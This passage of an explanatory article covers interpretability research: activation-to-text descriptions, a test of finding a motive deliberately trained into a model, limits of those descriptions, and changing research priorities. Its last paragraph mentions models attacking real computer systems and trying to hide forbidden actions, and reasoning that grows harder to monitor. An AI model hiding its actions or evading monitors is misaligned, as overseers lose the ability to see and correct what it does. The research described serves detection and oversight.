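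Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages. People once traced this kind of fault by reading a list of tokens. In a separate test, investigators without access to the training data tried to discover a motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. They succeeded only 12 to 15% of the time with the descriptions, and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

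Some descriptions are false. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text the model had read. A reader can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic advises looking for themes that recur across descriptions rather than trusting single statements. Producing hundreds of tokens for each activation also takes too much compute to do for every token of a long conversation.

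The aims of interpretability research have changed along with its tools. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems it could solve directly. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but this has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

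Researchers now inspect activations partly because a model's written reasoning, which people have relied on to see what it is doing, is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier versions without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Researchers also need to explain incidents in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Translating activations into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
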